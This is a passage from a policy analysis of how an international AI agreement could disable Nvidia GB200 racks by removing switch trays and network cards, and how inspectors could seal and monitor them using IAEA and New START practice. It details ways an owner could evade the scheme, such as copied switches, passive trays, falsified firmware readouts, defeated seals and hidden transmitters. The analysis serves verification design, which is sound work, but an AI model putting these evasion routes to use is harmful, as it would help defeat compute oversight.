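Nvidia designs the NVSwitch chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA is using Foxconn as the sole supplier of NVLink switches* relays a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN that Foxconn has exclusive rights to manufacture the NVLink switches for GB200 servers. Presumably Foxconn assembles the switch trays, since it doesn't make advanced chips.

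A copy of the NVLink switch chip would need 144 channels in each direction, two for each of its 72 ports. Each channel would have to send 200 gigabits per second down a single pair of wires. Few companies offered circuits this fast in May 2025, according to xpu.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* (2025). But Nvidia's rivals are working at the same speed. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* gives a speed of 200 gigabits per second for each lane of UALink, an open standard that competes with NVLink.

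The NVLink protocol may be harder to copy than the switch's circuits. NVLink lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly, so a copied switch would have to handle Nvidia's formats for addresses, error correction and flow control exactly as the GPUs do. Nvidia keeps these details secret, but a government could steal them, or work out many of them by recording the traffic between a working GPU and switch.

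The copy would also need firmware and a substitute for the management software that runs on the leader tray. It could leave out some features, such as computation in the switch chips. According to Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, each chip can perform 3.6 trillion operations per second on data passing through it, for example to add up results from several GPUs. Without this feature, the GPUs would have to do the additions themselves, which is slower but works.

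It is unclear whether a GPU checks cryptographically that the switch is genuine. If it does, anyone copying the switch would also have to extract a secret key from a real one or change the GPU's firmware. The answer matters a lot for an agreement, and Nvidia could provide it in a short public statement.

Designing an advanced chip and starting production typically takes two or three years, even for a company that already has the specification. A company without it would also need time to work out the protocol, though stolen design files or AI design tools could shorten the process. A company copying the chip could also accept a slower version. At half speed, each GPU would still have 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, as much as an H100, if its links can run at that speed.

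Nvidia could replace the trays much faster. Refitting 1,000 racks would take 18,000 switch chips. Even if each were the largest chip that standard equipment can print, about 60 would fit on a wafer, so TSMC would need to process a small order of roughly 300 wafers, plus some extra for defects. Advanced wafers take about three months to make, and packaging, testing and tray assembly would take some weeks more.

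Trays from the GB300 are likely to fit the GB200 because both use the same generation of NVLink. Trays from the newer Vera Rubin racks probably won't work. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that the new links send data in both directions at once over the same pair of wires, and each end subtracts its own signal to recover the other's. The GB200 uses a separate pair for each direction. A Vera Rubin switch would need a mode that supports the older method, and it isn't clear that it has one.

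### What NVLink Fusion allows

Since May 2025, Nvidia has licensed parts of NVLink to other companies under a programme called NVLink Fusion. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion Bringing NVLink to Third Party CPUs and Accelerators* notes that nobody could connect another company's AI chip to an NVLink network before then.

The programme began with two permitted designs:

- A company can attach its own CPU to Nvidia's GPUs. Fujitsu and Qualcomm were early partners for this, according to Nvidia.
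- A company can attach its own AI chip to Nvidia's CPUs and NVLink network. Nvidia supplies a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that goes into the same package as the customer's chip and handles the NVLink connection. Nvidia lists Amazon's Trainium4 as a chip that will use NVLink Fusion.

The Next Platform reported that licensees couldn't combine their own CPU with their own AI chip, or link their chips directly to one another. An Nvidia representative quoted in CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* called the two designs "a starting point". Nvidia seems to have relaxed the first restriction, as its later presentation lists support for custom CPUs and network cards alongside custom AI chips.

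According to the same presentation, customers can substitute their own CPU, AI chip, network card or Ethernet switch, but the NVLink switch still comes only from Nvidia. TechRadar's *Samsung will help Nvidia build custom non x86 CPU and XPU* adds that the custom chips must connect to Nvidia products and that Nvidia keeps control of the communication controllers.

Licensees therefore don't get the right to build a replacement switch. Those using the chiplet may also learn little about how to build one, because the chiplet contains everything specific to NVLink and connects to the rest of the package through a standard interface. Nvidia's partner list includes Marvell and Astera Labs, which both make chips for connecting other chips, but it doesn't indicate that either makes an NVLink switch. If Nvidia licensed one of them to make one, inspectors would have a second supplier to watch.

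The chiplets might also be a loophole. Each one provides a working set of NVLink ports, so an engineering team could try to build a makeshift switch by connecting several chiplets to a routing chip of its own. This might fail because the chiplets are meant for the GPU's end of a link, not the switch's end. But the team wouldn't have to copy the NVLink protocol, so inspectors who count switch chips should count these chiplets too.

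### Why rival networks don't fit

Broadcom's version of Ethernet for scale-up networks, Huawei's interconnect for its own AI chips, and UALink all do roughly the same job as NVLink, but none can be plugged into a GB200's spine.

The obstacle is that the GPU's 18 fast ports use NVLink, and the circuits for it are part of the chip. A UALink switch sends signals at a similar speed but arranges the data differently, so the GPU can't read it, and new software almost certainly can't fix that. Somebody could design an adapter, but one side would have to handle NVLink, which is the difficult part of copying Nvidia's switch.

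Rival equipment does work on the scale-out network, which connects the racks, because the network cards convert the GPU's data to Ethernet or InfiniBand. Patel and colleagues list Broadcom's Tomahawk chips among the options for GB200 clusters, and Chu and colleagues add Teralynx and Cisco's Silicon One for Vera Rubin. Removing the switches between racks would therefore do little to hinder an owner who still had network cards.

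Those cards can't replace much of the lost NVLink bandwidth, because the ConnectX-7 ports already run at their maximum of 50 gigabytes per second. Patel and colleagues put each BlueField card at 400 gigabits per second. Using both for GPU traffic would raise the total to about 75 gigabytes per second for each GPU, less than a tenth of what NVLink provides.

Replacing the ConnectX-7 network cards in a GB200 with ConnectX-8 cards would raise bandwidth by only about a quarter, although the ConnectX-8 is twice as fast, at 800 gigabits per second. In a GB200, data goes from the GPU to the CPU and then over PCIe 5 to the network card, as Chu and colleagues describe. Norton's diagram shows 16 PCIe lanes for each card, which can carry about 500 gigabits per second in each direction. The GB300 avoids this limit by connecting its GPUs directly to the faster cards.

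### Joining the GPUs without switches

NVLink can connect chips directly, without a switch. According to The Next Platform, Nvidia's P100 GPUs from 2016 each had four links, which connected them to one another and to an IBM processor. Nvidia has also announced the GB200 NVL4 board, which joins four Blackwell GPUs over NVLink, apparently without a switch chip. The GPUs in an NVL72 could plausibly work this way too, although their current firmware may not allow it.

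Each GPU has 18 links, so it can't connect directly to all 71 others in the rack. But the owner could divide the rack into four groups of 18 GPUs. Each GPU would use 17 of its links to reach the other members of its group, with one link to spare. Each pair within a group would have 50 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction.

That is much slower than NVLink when one GPU sends data to just one other. Patel and colleagues note this weakness in AMD's and Intel's 2024 chips, which also connected directly. But in expert parallelism, a GPU sends data to many others at once. If it sent equal amounts to all 17, it could use 850 gigabytes per second, nearly as much as with the switches.

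Connecting GPUs in groups of four would be simpler. Each pair could have six links, or 300 gigabytes per second, which would make a stripped compute tray a reasonably capable small server.

If the spine were still in place, the owner might not need new cables at the back of the rack. The cables from all 72 GPUs end at the slots where the switch trays used to be. A tray containing only connectors and wires could join these cables in pairs, with a different set of GPU pairs for each of the 18 missing switch chips. That would be enough sets to connect every GPU to all 17 of its partners.

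Signal loss is one obstacle, because a passive tray would make the original signal cross the spine twice, whereas a real switch receives the signal and sends out a fresh one. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia uses special cables even for the short distance inside a switch tray, because at this speed the circuit board would lose too much of the signal and cause interference. Amplifying chips might help, and they describe cables that contain such chips for the version of the rack that spans two cabinets.

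The software is probably a bigger obstacle. Nvidia's tools configure the GPUs for a system with switches, and the company has no reason to support this arrangement in an NVL72. The owner would have to change the driver and perhaps protected firmware. That might be impossible, but the hardware would be far easier to make than an NVSwitch.

Inspectors should therefore treat any object in an empty switch slot as suspicious, even if it contains no chips. Removing the spine as well would be safer, because the owner would then need to make or buy a new set of cables. The experiment suggested earlier, starting a rack with no switch trays, could include an attempt to link two GPUs directly.

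### The copper cartridges

In 2024, Patel and colleagues named the American company Amphenol as the main initial supplier of the spine and reported three sources in all. They didn't name the other two in the part they published for free.

In Nvidia's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), operations chief Deb Shoquist calls the cartridge the most complex interconnect assembly Amphenol has ever built. It has 1,500 small cable legs, with fewer than one defect per million. Amphenol makes it in Vietnam and built more than a hundred automated production lines for it.

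A government restoring a few hundred racks wouldn't need to match this. The GB200 has 5,184 pairs of wires, or 1,296 per cartridge. If a copier's defect rate were 100 per million, a hundred times Amphenol's limit, about one cartridge in eight would have a fault. The copier could test every cartridge and repair or discard the bad ones. Amphenol needs low defect rates and automation because it must supply huge numbers of cartridges on a commercial schedule.

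The connectors are the difficult part to make. According to Patel and colleagues, most of the cost is in the connectors and in attaching the cables to them, because signals in neighbouring pairs must not interfere. More companies are acquiring this skill. In September 2026, Foxconn Interconnect Technology, an Amphenol competitor, obtained a licence for Amphenol's patents on high-speed backplane connectors (Tu, 2026, *FIT wins Amphenol patent license, expands AI interconnect push*). It isn't clear whether the licence covers the connectors in Nvidia's racks. Molex's *Backplane Connectors* describes a competing system that runs at 224 gigabits per second, but doesn't mention whether it fits Nvidia's racks.

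China may have suitable companies too. Nvidia lists more than 40 firms that build infrastructure for its Blackwell racks, including the Chinese cable and connector maker Luxshare. The list doesn't show who makes cartridges, but a company that already supplies parts for these racks would have a head start in making them.

Nvidia has also published part of the design through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Its October 2024 contribution covers the GB200 rack and trays, including the steel frame, the busbar, the coolant manifolds and the shape of the trays. Nvidia says it provided the cartridges' dimensions and exact mounting positions, but it doesn't mention providing the design of the connectors or the switch chips.

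This describes the outside of a cartridge but not the inside, though anyone with an intact spine could trace the wiring with a cable tester or take a cartridge apart. The published tray dimensions might be more useful to another supplier, since a copied switch or a passive tray would have to line up with the power, coolant and cable connectors at the back.

Vera Rubin racks could be another source. Chu and colleagues report that these racks have the same number of cables and connectors as the GB200, with the same connectors in the same position on the GPU boards. If the cartridges are interchangeable, factories will keep producing spines that fit a GB200 long after Nvidia stops selling it. An agreement that removed only the spine would then be fairly easy to undo.

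### Transceivers and network cards

Each GPU in a GB200 rack usually has a 400G SR4 transceiver, which sends four beams of light, each carrying 100 gigabits per second. The transceiver type and the module's shape follow industry standards, so an owner can mix modules from different makers, although some equipment uses software to reject modules from unapproved suppliers.

SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* notes that the ratio of transceivers to GPUs is the same as in H100 clusters. Replacing all 72,000 rack-side modules on 1,000 racks would therefore take fewer modules than one cluster of 100,000 H100s uses on its GPU side.

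InnoLight, a Chinese company, and Fabrinet, which has its main factories in Thailand, made the vast majority of Nvidia's transceivers before the GB200. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia was adding Eoptolink, another Chinese company, as a supplier for the GB200. Buyers don't have to get transceivers through Nvidia, and Chu and colleagues note that Nvidia-branded ones tend to cost much more than generic equivalents.

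Optical transceivers are currently in tight supply. Shoquist says Nvidia's optical suppliers don't yet have the scale or capital to build factories for the volume it needs, so Nvidia has invested in two American suppliers, Coherent and Lumentum. But an agreement that stopped companies from building large new clusters would also reduce demand for transceivers, so an owner trying to replace its modules might find plenty of factories with spare capacity.

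American export controls on finished modules would have little effect on China, which makes its own. Controls on the chips inside them might have more. Most fast modules contain a signal processor, and Patel and colleagues report that the American company Marvell supplied all of these for Nvidia's H100 generation, with Broadcom, also American, becoming a second supplier for the next. Even this control would have gaps, because Eoptolink was also working on modules that don't use the processor.

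The copper cables that could replace transceivers between nearby racks are cheap too. Patel and colleagues give a retail price of $162 for a 400-gigabit cable. At that price, one cable for every GPU in a rack worth about $3 million would cost less than $12,000 in total.

Network cards are harder to replace than transceivers, which is another reason to remove the cards themselves. The GB200's ConnectX-7 card uses the same Nvidia chip as the cards in most H100 servers, but its board has an unusual shape. Patel and colleagues describe how a company could use a different card, as they expected Amazon to do. The company would need an adapter board, a separate PCIe switch and a taller tray with better airflow. A standard NVL72 tray is too thin for this setup, so an owner might have to rebuild it.

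The cable set between each card and its socket is another weak point for the owner. According to Chu and colleagues, only Amphenol supplies it, and workers can easily damage it during assembly. Inspectors could have it removed along with the cards, which would take little extra work because the tray would already be open.

### What inspectors and export controls could cover

Switch trays suit production monitoring well. Every NVL72 needs exactly nine, so inspectors could compare the number of trays leaving the factory with the number needed for new racks and approved repairs. They could also check TSMC's output of switch chips against the number of trays Foxconn assembles.

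Nvidia's supply contracts could help inspectors identify parts makers. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that the company is reserving capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain through 2028, from the base layers of chip packages to optical parts. *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Supply Chain Market, 2026) describes Foxconn expanding its work on Nvidia's GPU and networking products. The contracts presumably record who makes what and in what quantities, but the companies would have to agree to show them to inspectors.

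Export controls would need to name the switch tray explicitly, because the American thresholds from 2023 are based on computing performance, and a threshold low enough to cover the switch chip would also cover a PlayStation 5. The chip performs 3.6 trillion operations per second, compared with the 1,048 trillion that a GB200 GPU achieves in training.

The times in the table are rough judgements for a first useful batch, not published figures.

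| Part | Who could supply it | How soon | Export controls | Production monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch trays | Nvidia, with TSMC and Foxconn | Weeks if production is running; four to six months after a restart | Effective if they name the part | Good |
| Copied switch trays | A government or large chip company | Two to four years, less with stolen designs | Could restrict chipmaking and fast circuits | Poor if the factory is secret |
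| Copper cartridges | Amphenol, two other sources, perhaps other connector makers | Weeks from an existing line; six to twelve months from a new one | Partly effective | Fair, if inspectors count connectors too |
| ConnectX cards | Nvidia; other makers after rebuilding the tray | Weeks; several months | Effective for Nvidia's cards | Fair |
| Transceivers | Many companies, including large Chinese ones | Days to weeks | Weak against China | Poor |

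The table omits passive trays for linking GPUs directly because nobody knows whether they would work. If they do, they would need to be watched as closely as the cartridges, since they use the same connectors.

### Control by one country

Having a single supplier makes inspection easier, but it gives the United States a lot of power over who can restore their racks. Nvidia is an American company, so the US government could tell it to resume production for American owners and refuse everyone else. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, but it also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

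If several countries destroyed their switch trays and the agreement later collapsed, American owners might have new trays within six months, while owners in Europe or the Gulf would have to wait for the US government's permission. For a country on bad terms with the United States, the loss could be close to permanent. Such a country might reasonably prefer to store the trays in a third country, even though storage would let every country restore its racks faster.

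China is in a different position because Huawei makes both AI chips and the interconnect for them. If each side mostly removed parts from machines made by its own suppliers, each could order replacements from those suppliers, and neither could safely rely on the other's supplier to refuse. Monitoring would then have to cover Huawei's factories as well as Nvidia's suppliers.

The parties could reduce the imbalance by posting inspectors from both sides at the factories and requiring joint approval for any batch of replacement switches. This wouldn't physically stop a government from ordering more, but the wafers take about three months to make, so inspectors at the chip factory could see a large order long before any trays reached a data centre. The other side could then start restoring its own racks.

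## How could a stripped rack's configuration be recorded and sealed?

Inspectors could watch the parts being removed, record serial numbers and photograph the stripped rack, then seal it and return at random times. This wouldn't stop the owner from refitting parts, but it could make secret refitting very risky, provided that inspectors discover it before the owner finishes a training run.

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for recording and sealing the configuration of a stripped AI rack. The steps below are based on the practices of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

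### A possible procedure

Suppose an agreement requires the owner of a GB200 rack to give up all nine switch trays and all the network cards, while the copper spine stays in place.

1. The owner declares the rack's location, its model, its parts and the parts that will come out. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but it gives inspectors something to check. New START, the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, worked this way: according to the Congressional Research Service, inspections let each side confirm what the other had declared.
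2. Inspectors copy the serial numbers from all 27 trays and from the boards inside them. Because an owner can print new labels, they also take close-up photographs of scratches and solder marks, which are much harder to copy. Together these show whether a tray is the same one on the next visit.
3. Inspectors photograph the front and back of the rack from fixed positions. The photographs show how the trays, cables and pipes looked on that day, but not what is inside a closed tray.
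4. The owner reads out the electronic inventory and the status of every link. In a complete rack, each GPU should report 18 active NVLink connections.
5. The owner's technicians remove the parts while inspectors watch, check off each serial number and pack the parts into sealed crates. The owner then repeats the readout, which should show no active NVLink connections.
6. The technicians fit a perforated panel over the empty switch slots, rigid covers over the spine's exposed connectors, and plugs in the empty network sockets.
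7. Inspectors seal the panel, the connector covers and the lid of each compute tray, and photograph every seal.
8. Inspectors return at short notice, choose racks at random and compare them with the records.

The witnessed removal is the best evidence in this list, because it connects the serial numbers to real objects and doesn't depend on any electronics. The connector covers are also important, because without them somebody could slide in a passive tray that joins the GPUs directly.

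The electronic readouts are the weakest evidence. Link counts, firmware versions and electronic serial numbers all pass through software that the owner controls, so the owner could falsify them to make a refitted rack appear to have no links. Counters inside Nvidia's H100 already measure traffic on its NVLink and PCIe connections, but Ansari considers such counters weak evidence against an adversary because they are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging.

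The readouts are still worth collecting because they take little effort and catch honest mistakes. An owner who wanted to fake them would also have to keep the fakes consistent across every rack for years. A chip that signs its identity with a secret key would be better than a printed label, although Scher and Thiergart warn, in discussing location checks, that anyone who extracts the key can impersonate the chip. Even a genuine signature only identifies the chip and doesn't show what somebody has plugged in next to it.

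### The seals and cameras of nuclear inspectors

The IAEA already does this kind of work on a large scale. It reports that in 2021 its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, and a core group of about 275 inspectors covered more than 1,300 sites.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's traditional seal is a metal cap about the size of a coin. Wagman explains in *Small device, big effect* that an inspector threads a wire around the item and snaps the cap shut over the ends. To check the seal, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and sends the cap and wire to Vienna. Staff there compare the marks inside the cap with earlier images.

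The IAEA is replacing this seal with one made of aluminium and polycarbonate, which needs no tools or batteries. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching the new seal and compares them with new ones on the next visit, which gives a result on the spot. The seal reader also logs where, when and by whom the seal was attached, according to the IAEA.

The COBRA seal uses a loop of plastic optical fibre instead of a wire. Closing the seal fixes the ends of the fibre's many strands in a random pattern. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes how an inspector shines light into the loop and photographs the pattern. If somebody cuts the loop and closes it again, the new pattern shouldn't match the photograph. About 1,000 of these seals were in use when the IAEA wrote *Equipment Used in Safeguards*.

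The EOSS, an electronic seal, also has a fibre loop, but it sends a pulse of laser light around the loop about eight times a second. It records the time and length of every opening. If somebody breaks into the housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to prove its records are genuine. Inspectors can read the seal with a special device or query it remotely, so it is the only one of these seals that could raise an alarm the same day.

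Cameras cover the time between visits. The IAEA sets them to take pictures often enough to capture any moving item at least twice, which also shows its direction. If installing a switch tray takes half an hour, one picture every five minutes would be enough. One of the agency's older cameras could store up to 150,000 pictures, which is about 17 months at that rate. But someone can plug in a transceiver in a minute, so the camera would need to take a picture about every 20 seconds, which would fill the same memory in five weeks.

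A data centre with 1,000 racks would need 200 cameras to watch both the fronts and the backs, if each camera covered ten racks from one side. For comparison, the IAEA has reported using just over 1,400 worldwide.

### Sealing a machine that runs hot and breaks down

Nuclear inspectors mostly seal things that stay shut, such as casks of spent fuel. An AI rack is harder to seal because it runs constantly, has openings for air and coolant, and needs repairs.

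A seal is useful only if the container has no other way in. The IAEA treats the container, wire and seal as one system, and its inspectors examine all three. A seal on a rack's front panel would achieve little if somebody could reach the switch slots by removing a side panel. The rack would need a rigid cage around the empty slots, or seals on every panel that gives access to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that somebody still has to design and manufacture.

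Heat is probably a smaller problem. Metal seals should tolerate the warm air behind a rack, but batteries and plastic fibres age faster in heat. Inspectors would therefore want to put electronic and fibre-optic seals at the cooler front. Adhesive seals are a poor choice anywhere on the rack because the IAEA intends them for periods of 24 hours or less.

The number of seals is a bigger difficulty. Each rack would need 20 (one for the panel, one for the connector covers and 18 for the compute trays), so 1,000 racks would need 20,000. That is over two-thirds of all the seals that the IAEA verified in 2021. One EOSS seal could cover dozens of racks, because its loop can be more than a kilometre long, but a technician would then have to open the seal to repair any one of them.

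Repairs would be frequent. If 1% of compute trays needed opening each month, a site with 1,000 racks would have about six openings a day. Sweden's planned nuclear waste repository raises a similar problem, because workers there will seal and unseal containers almost daily for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application, verification, and removal* (2017), IAEA practice allows a site's operator to attach seals or remove them, but not both. An owner who could do both might open a tray, change it and reseal it before an inspector looked.

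Sealing the lids of the compute trays, instead of fixing the trays to the rack, would avoid many of these openings. A technician could then pull out a faulty tray with its seal intact and replace it with a spare that inspectors had already checked and sealed. The faulty trays could go into a locked store until an inspector came to watch a batch of repairs. A large site would probably still need resident inspectors, because coolant leaks can't be left until the next visit.

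Technicians will also break some seals by accident. If they broke 0.5% of 20,000 seals in a year, there would be about two incidents a week. The agreement would need a routine procedure for these, such as a report within a few hours and a check of the rack within a day or two. If every incident became a diplomatic dispute, both governments would soon stop taking broken seals seriously.

### The chance of finding an altered rack

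Suppose a site has *N* = 1,000 stripped racks, the owner has secretly refitted *k* of them, and inspectors check *n* racks at random. The chance that they miss every refitted rack is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. The exact chance, which the table uses, is the number of ways to choose *n* racks from the *N* − *k* that were not refitted, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all *N*.

| Racks inspected, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one if 1 is altered | If 10 are altered | If 50 are altered |
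|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 93% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack, inspectors would need to check 57 racks if 50 are altered, about 260 if ten are altered and 950 if only one is.

Random checks are therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones. Yet even ten restored racks would exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in only about 15 days. Inspectors checking 20 racks a week would probably make two visits in that time and have only a 33% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The chance would rise to 91% after 12 weeks, but the training run would be over by then.

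Inspectors can check for switch trays by looking at every rack. At one minute per gap, one inspector could check all 1,000 racks in about 17 hours. Random selection would then be for slower work, such as opening compute trays to see whether the network cards are back. Ten altered racks would contain 180 altered trays out of 18,000, and opening 300 trays at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At up to 100 minutes a tray, that could take 500 hours, so inspectors would normally rely on the lid seals and open only a few trays.

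The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every altered rack they check. If they missed one in five, their chance of finding at least one of ten altered racks with 100 checks would fall from 65% to about 57%.

It also assumes that the owner can't remove the switch trays before the visit. Ten refitted racks contain 90 trays. If removing each one takes about an hour of work, 90 technicians could take them all out in an hour. A day's notice would therefore make the visit almost useless unless cameras were running.

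The IAEA also decides how often to visit by estimating how long a country would need to break the rules. The shortest category in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) covers anything that would take up to two years. Restoring a useful number of racks takes days or weeks, so inspectors couldn't rely mainly on occasional visits and would need seals and cameras that report remotely. The agency has approved routine remote data transmission for reactors in the United Arab Emirates, according to the same document.

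### How far can seals be trusted?

Studies have generally found that a skilled person with enough time and practice can defeat many common seals without leaving signs that a routine check would catch. The risk grows with time, because attackers can study a design for as long as it is in use and plan an attack on an individual seal for as long as it stays on a container. Specialists therefore recommend replacing individual seals regularly.

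This is a serious concern when the attacker is a government, which could practise on copies of the seals and would own the building where they are used. The IAEA accepts that its seals could be defeated. It has an independent organisation look for weaknesses in every seal system it authorises, and it stresses that seals provide no physical protection.

The usual reply is that inspectors shouldn't depend on one device. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers each plausible route for removing it with two devices that don't share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. In 2024–25 it approved such a system for a dry storage facility in Brazil. To refit a rack unnoticed, an owner would have to defeat the seal, get past the camera and avoid detection during random visits, and refitting hundreds of racks would mean doing this hundreds of times. The reply is convincing for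 large violations, but less so for a few racks that the cameras cover badly.

Staff could also reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, but note that the success of both depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Secretly refitting 100 racks would require dozens of technicians to keep quiet.

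None of this helps if a government shuts the inspectors out. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had stopped all on-the-ground verification in Iran in February. Seals provide no information if nobody can inspect them, and a government can also cut off cameras that transmit remotely. The other parties would then have to assume that the owner had started refitting racks the day the data stopped.

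### Links that nobody declared

Removing and sealing the official connections doesn't rule out unofficial ones. An owner might run a thin fibre under the floor, connect a second cable to a management port or hide a radio transmitter in a tray. Inspectors would therefore have to look for added hardware as well as check that the removed parts are still missing. Scher and Thiergart also want to monitor the supply of approved slow cables, in case somebody has secretly built them to run faster.

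The concern about hidden transmitters is based partly on an experiment in which researchers efficiently trained billion-parameter models across groups of chips connected at only 500 megabits per second.

For stripped racks, the proposed Faraday cages would have to enclose each group of chips that is supposed to be isolated. Shielding the whole room would stop signals from leaving the building but would not stop two trays in the room from communicating. If every compute tray is its own pod, each rack needs 18 shields, and each shield needs openings for power, coolant, air and the permitted cable. Metal mesh can let air through while blocking most radio waves. The opening for the shared busbar is harder to secure, because a hidden device might send data over the busbar, much as household adapters send data over mains wiring.

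Interference limits how far a cheater could take the wireless method. Transmitters in one room interfere when they use the same frequencies, so a thousand trays couldn't simply all use 500 megabits per second at once. Inspectors could leave radio receivers in the room to listen for unexplained signals. Receivers brought only on visits would be easier to evade, since the owner could turn the transmitters off during them. Shielding seems more necessary and more practical for isolated racks, which need far fewer links than isolated trays.

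People can also carry data by hand. The drives in one compute tray hold about 15 terabytes, so moving a full set from one tray to another in an hour matches a link of about 4 gigabytes per second. Sealed covers over the drive bays would prevent this, and cameras should show technicians moving drives every hour. The covers would have to come off when the owner loaded a new model under supervision.

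### Submarines, bombers and New START

The United States and Russia have already argued over whether removing parts is enough. New START, which entered into force in February 2011, gave each side seven years to meet its limits. The text reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) allows 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 warheads. Deep Cuts, an arms control project, describes a third limit of 800 that also includes launchers without missiles, so an empty submarine tube still counted.

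To get under the limits, the United States converted some of its weapons so that they would no longer count. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), a website that follows Russia's arsenal, the United States disabled 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines. It removed the gas generators that push the missiles out of the tubes and bolted the covers shut. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. According to the website, this apparently mainly involved a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to the aircraft.

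In February 2018, just as the limits took effect, Russia complained that it couldn't confirm that the tubes and bombers were incapable of carrying nuclear weapons. The United States replied that the treaty didn't require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could keep using its inspections to check that the tubes were still disabled. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the number of inspections at 18 a year, all at short notice.

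The treaty's wording partly supported both sides. It required a conversion to be done so that "the other Party can confirm the results". If the procedure was ambiguous, the converting side had to demonstrate it, but the treaty didn't say the demonstration had to satisfy anyone. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* at first thought Russia probably had a point, and that the United States should pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar. It softened this view after a closer look at the protocol, which allowed either a physical change to the tube or the removal of parts such as gas generators.

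The conversions seem to have been reversible. The US Air Force estimated that undoing part of the work would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*), a trivial sum by the standards of nuclear weapons.

The two governments appear never to have settled the argument. In 2017 they considered a joint statement that would only have set out their disagreement, but they did not issue one. Russia still listed the 56 launchers and 41 bombers among its complaints when it suspended the treaty in February 2023, according to Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. That was less than two weeks after the United States announced that Russia was failing to comply. The State Department (2025) reports that the United States responded by withholding its own data starting in March and its notifications starting in June.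 Gebara (2026) confirms in testimony to the US Congress that New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, but little agreement on what a new deal would look like.

The conversion dispute probably didn't cause the collapse, which came during Russia's war in Ukraine. But it gave Russia a grievance it could repeat for years, and a similar dispute over racks would be easy to start. A stripped rack closely resembles a Trident tube without its gas generator, because in both the expensive part remains and the missing part can be replaced.

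Negotiators could avoid some of this by writing down the exact procedure and having both sides approve it on a demonstration rack before anyone strips the rest. They should decide whether a stripped rack still counts towards any limit on chips, as an empty tube did. They should also state that the change is reversible and counts only while inspections continue. A rule that names one part may not fit the other side's equipment. For example, a reader of the website pointed out that one type of Russian launcher had no gas generators to remove.

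The dispute also covered four American "training silos", which the United States left undeclared because they couldn't launch a missile. Russia noted that the treaty had no such category. AI companies might similarly want to keep a few intact racks for training technicians or testing repairs. The agreement should list those racks individually, since they would also be useful for practising a breakout.

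New START was an easier case in one respect, because it involved 97 converted launchers and bombers, each large, valuable and easy to identify, and 18 inspections a year could cover a meaningful share of them. An AI agreement might involve tens of thousands of racks that look the same.

### What the owner would have to reveal

Owners would have reasonable objections to these inspections, even though inspectors don't need the model, data or code. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that governments may see on-site inspections as intrusive and a threat to their sovereignty.

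Serial numbers could reveal when and from whom the owner bought its chips, which matters to a country that obtained some of them despite export controls. Photographs could show the layout of the cooling and power systems to someone planning sabotage. Cameras might record staff, visitors and computer screens. An inspector allowed to touch a tray could plug a device into it.

The owner can limit most of the security and privacy risks of inspection. Its technicians can do all the handling while inspectors watch, and inspectors can be barred from bringing devices that connect to the network. Temporary screens can hide neighbouring equipment. Both sides can examine the cameras before installation, and encrypted pictures can stay in the building in a jointly sealed safe unless someone has a reason to look at them. Keeping the pictures on site would protect privacy but would be slower than remote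 monitoring. A compromise would be to transmit only the status of the electronic seals and cameras.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called cryptographic escrow, in which one side encrypts a complete declaration, gives it to the other and later unlocks only selected parts. The owner of 1,000 racks could use this to commit to every serial number on the first day and then reveal only the numbers for the racks that inspectors choose. The owner can't change the list afterwards, so inspectors would catch a false entry if they picked it.

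The removed network cards and switch trays can store settings and security keys, which the owner won't want in a foreign warehouse. Inspectors could let technicians erase this data before packing, since the agreement covers only the hardware.

Some sites may still be off limits. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors never need to enter one. Moving racks that are already inside a military base may be easier than negotiating access. The agreement should set out the details of access, seals and cameras from the start. According to ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), the IAEA can install its own seals and cameras only where the country has agreed to this in advance. An owner who could still argue about camera positions after the racks were stripped could easily delay the first inspection.

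## Does the method work on other AI servers and racks?

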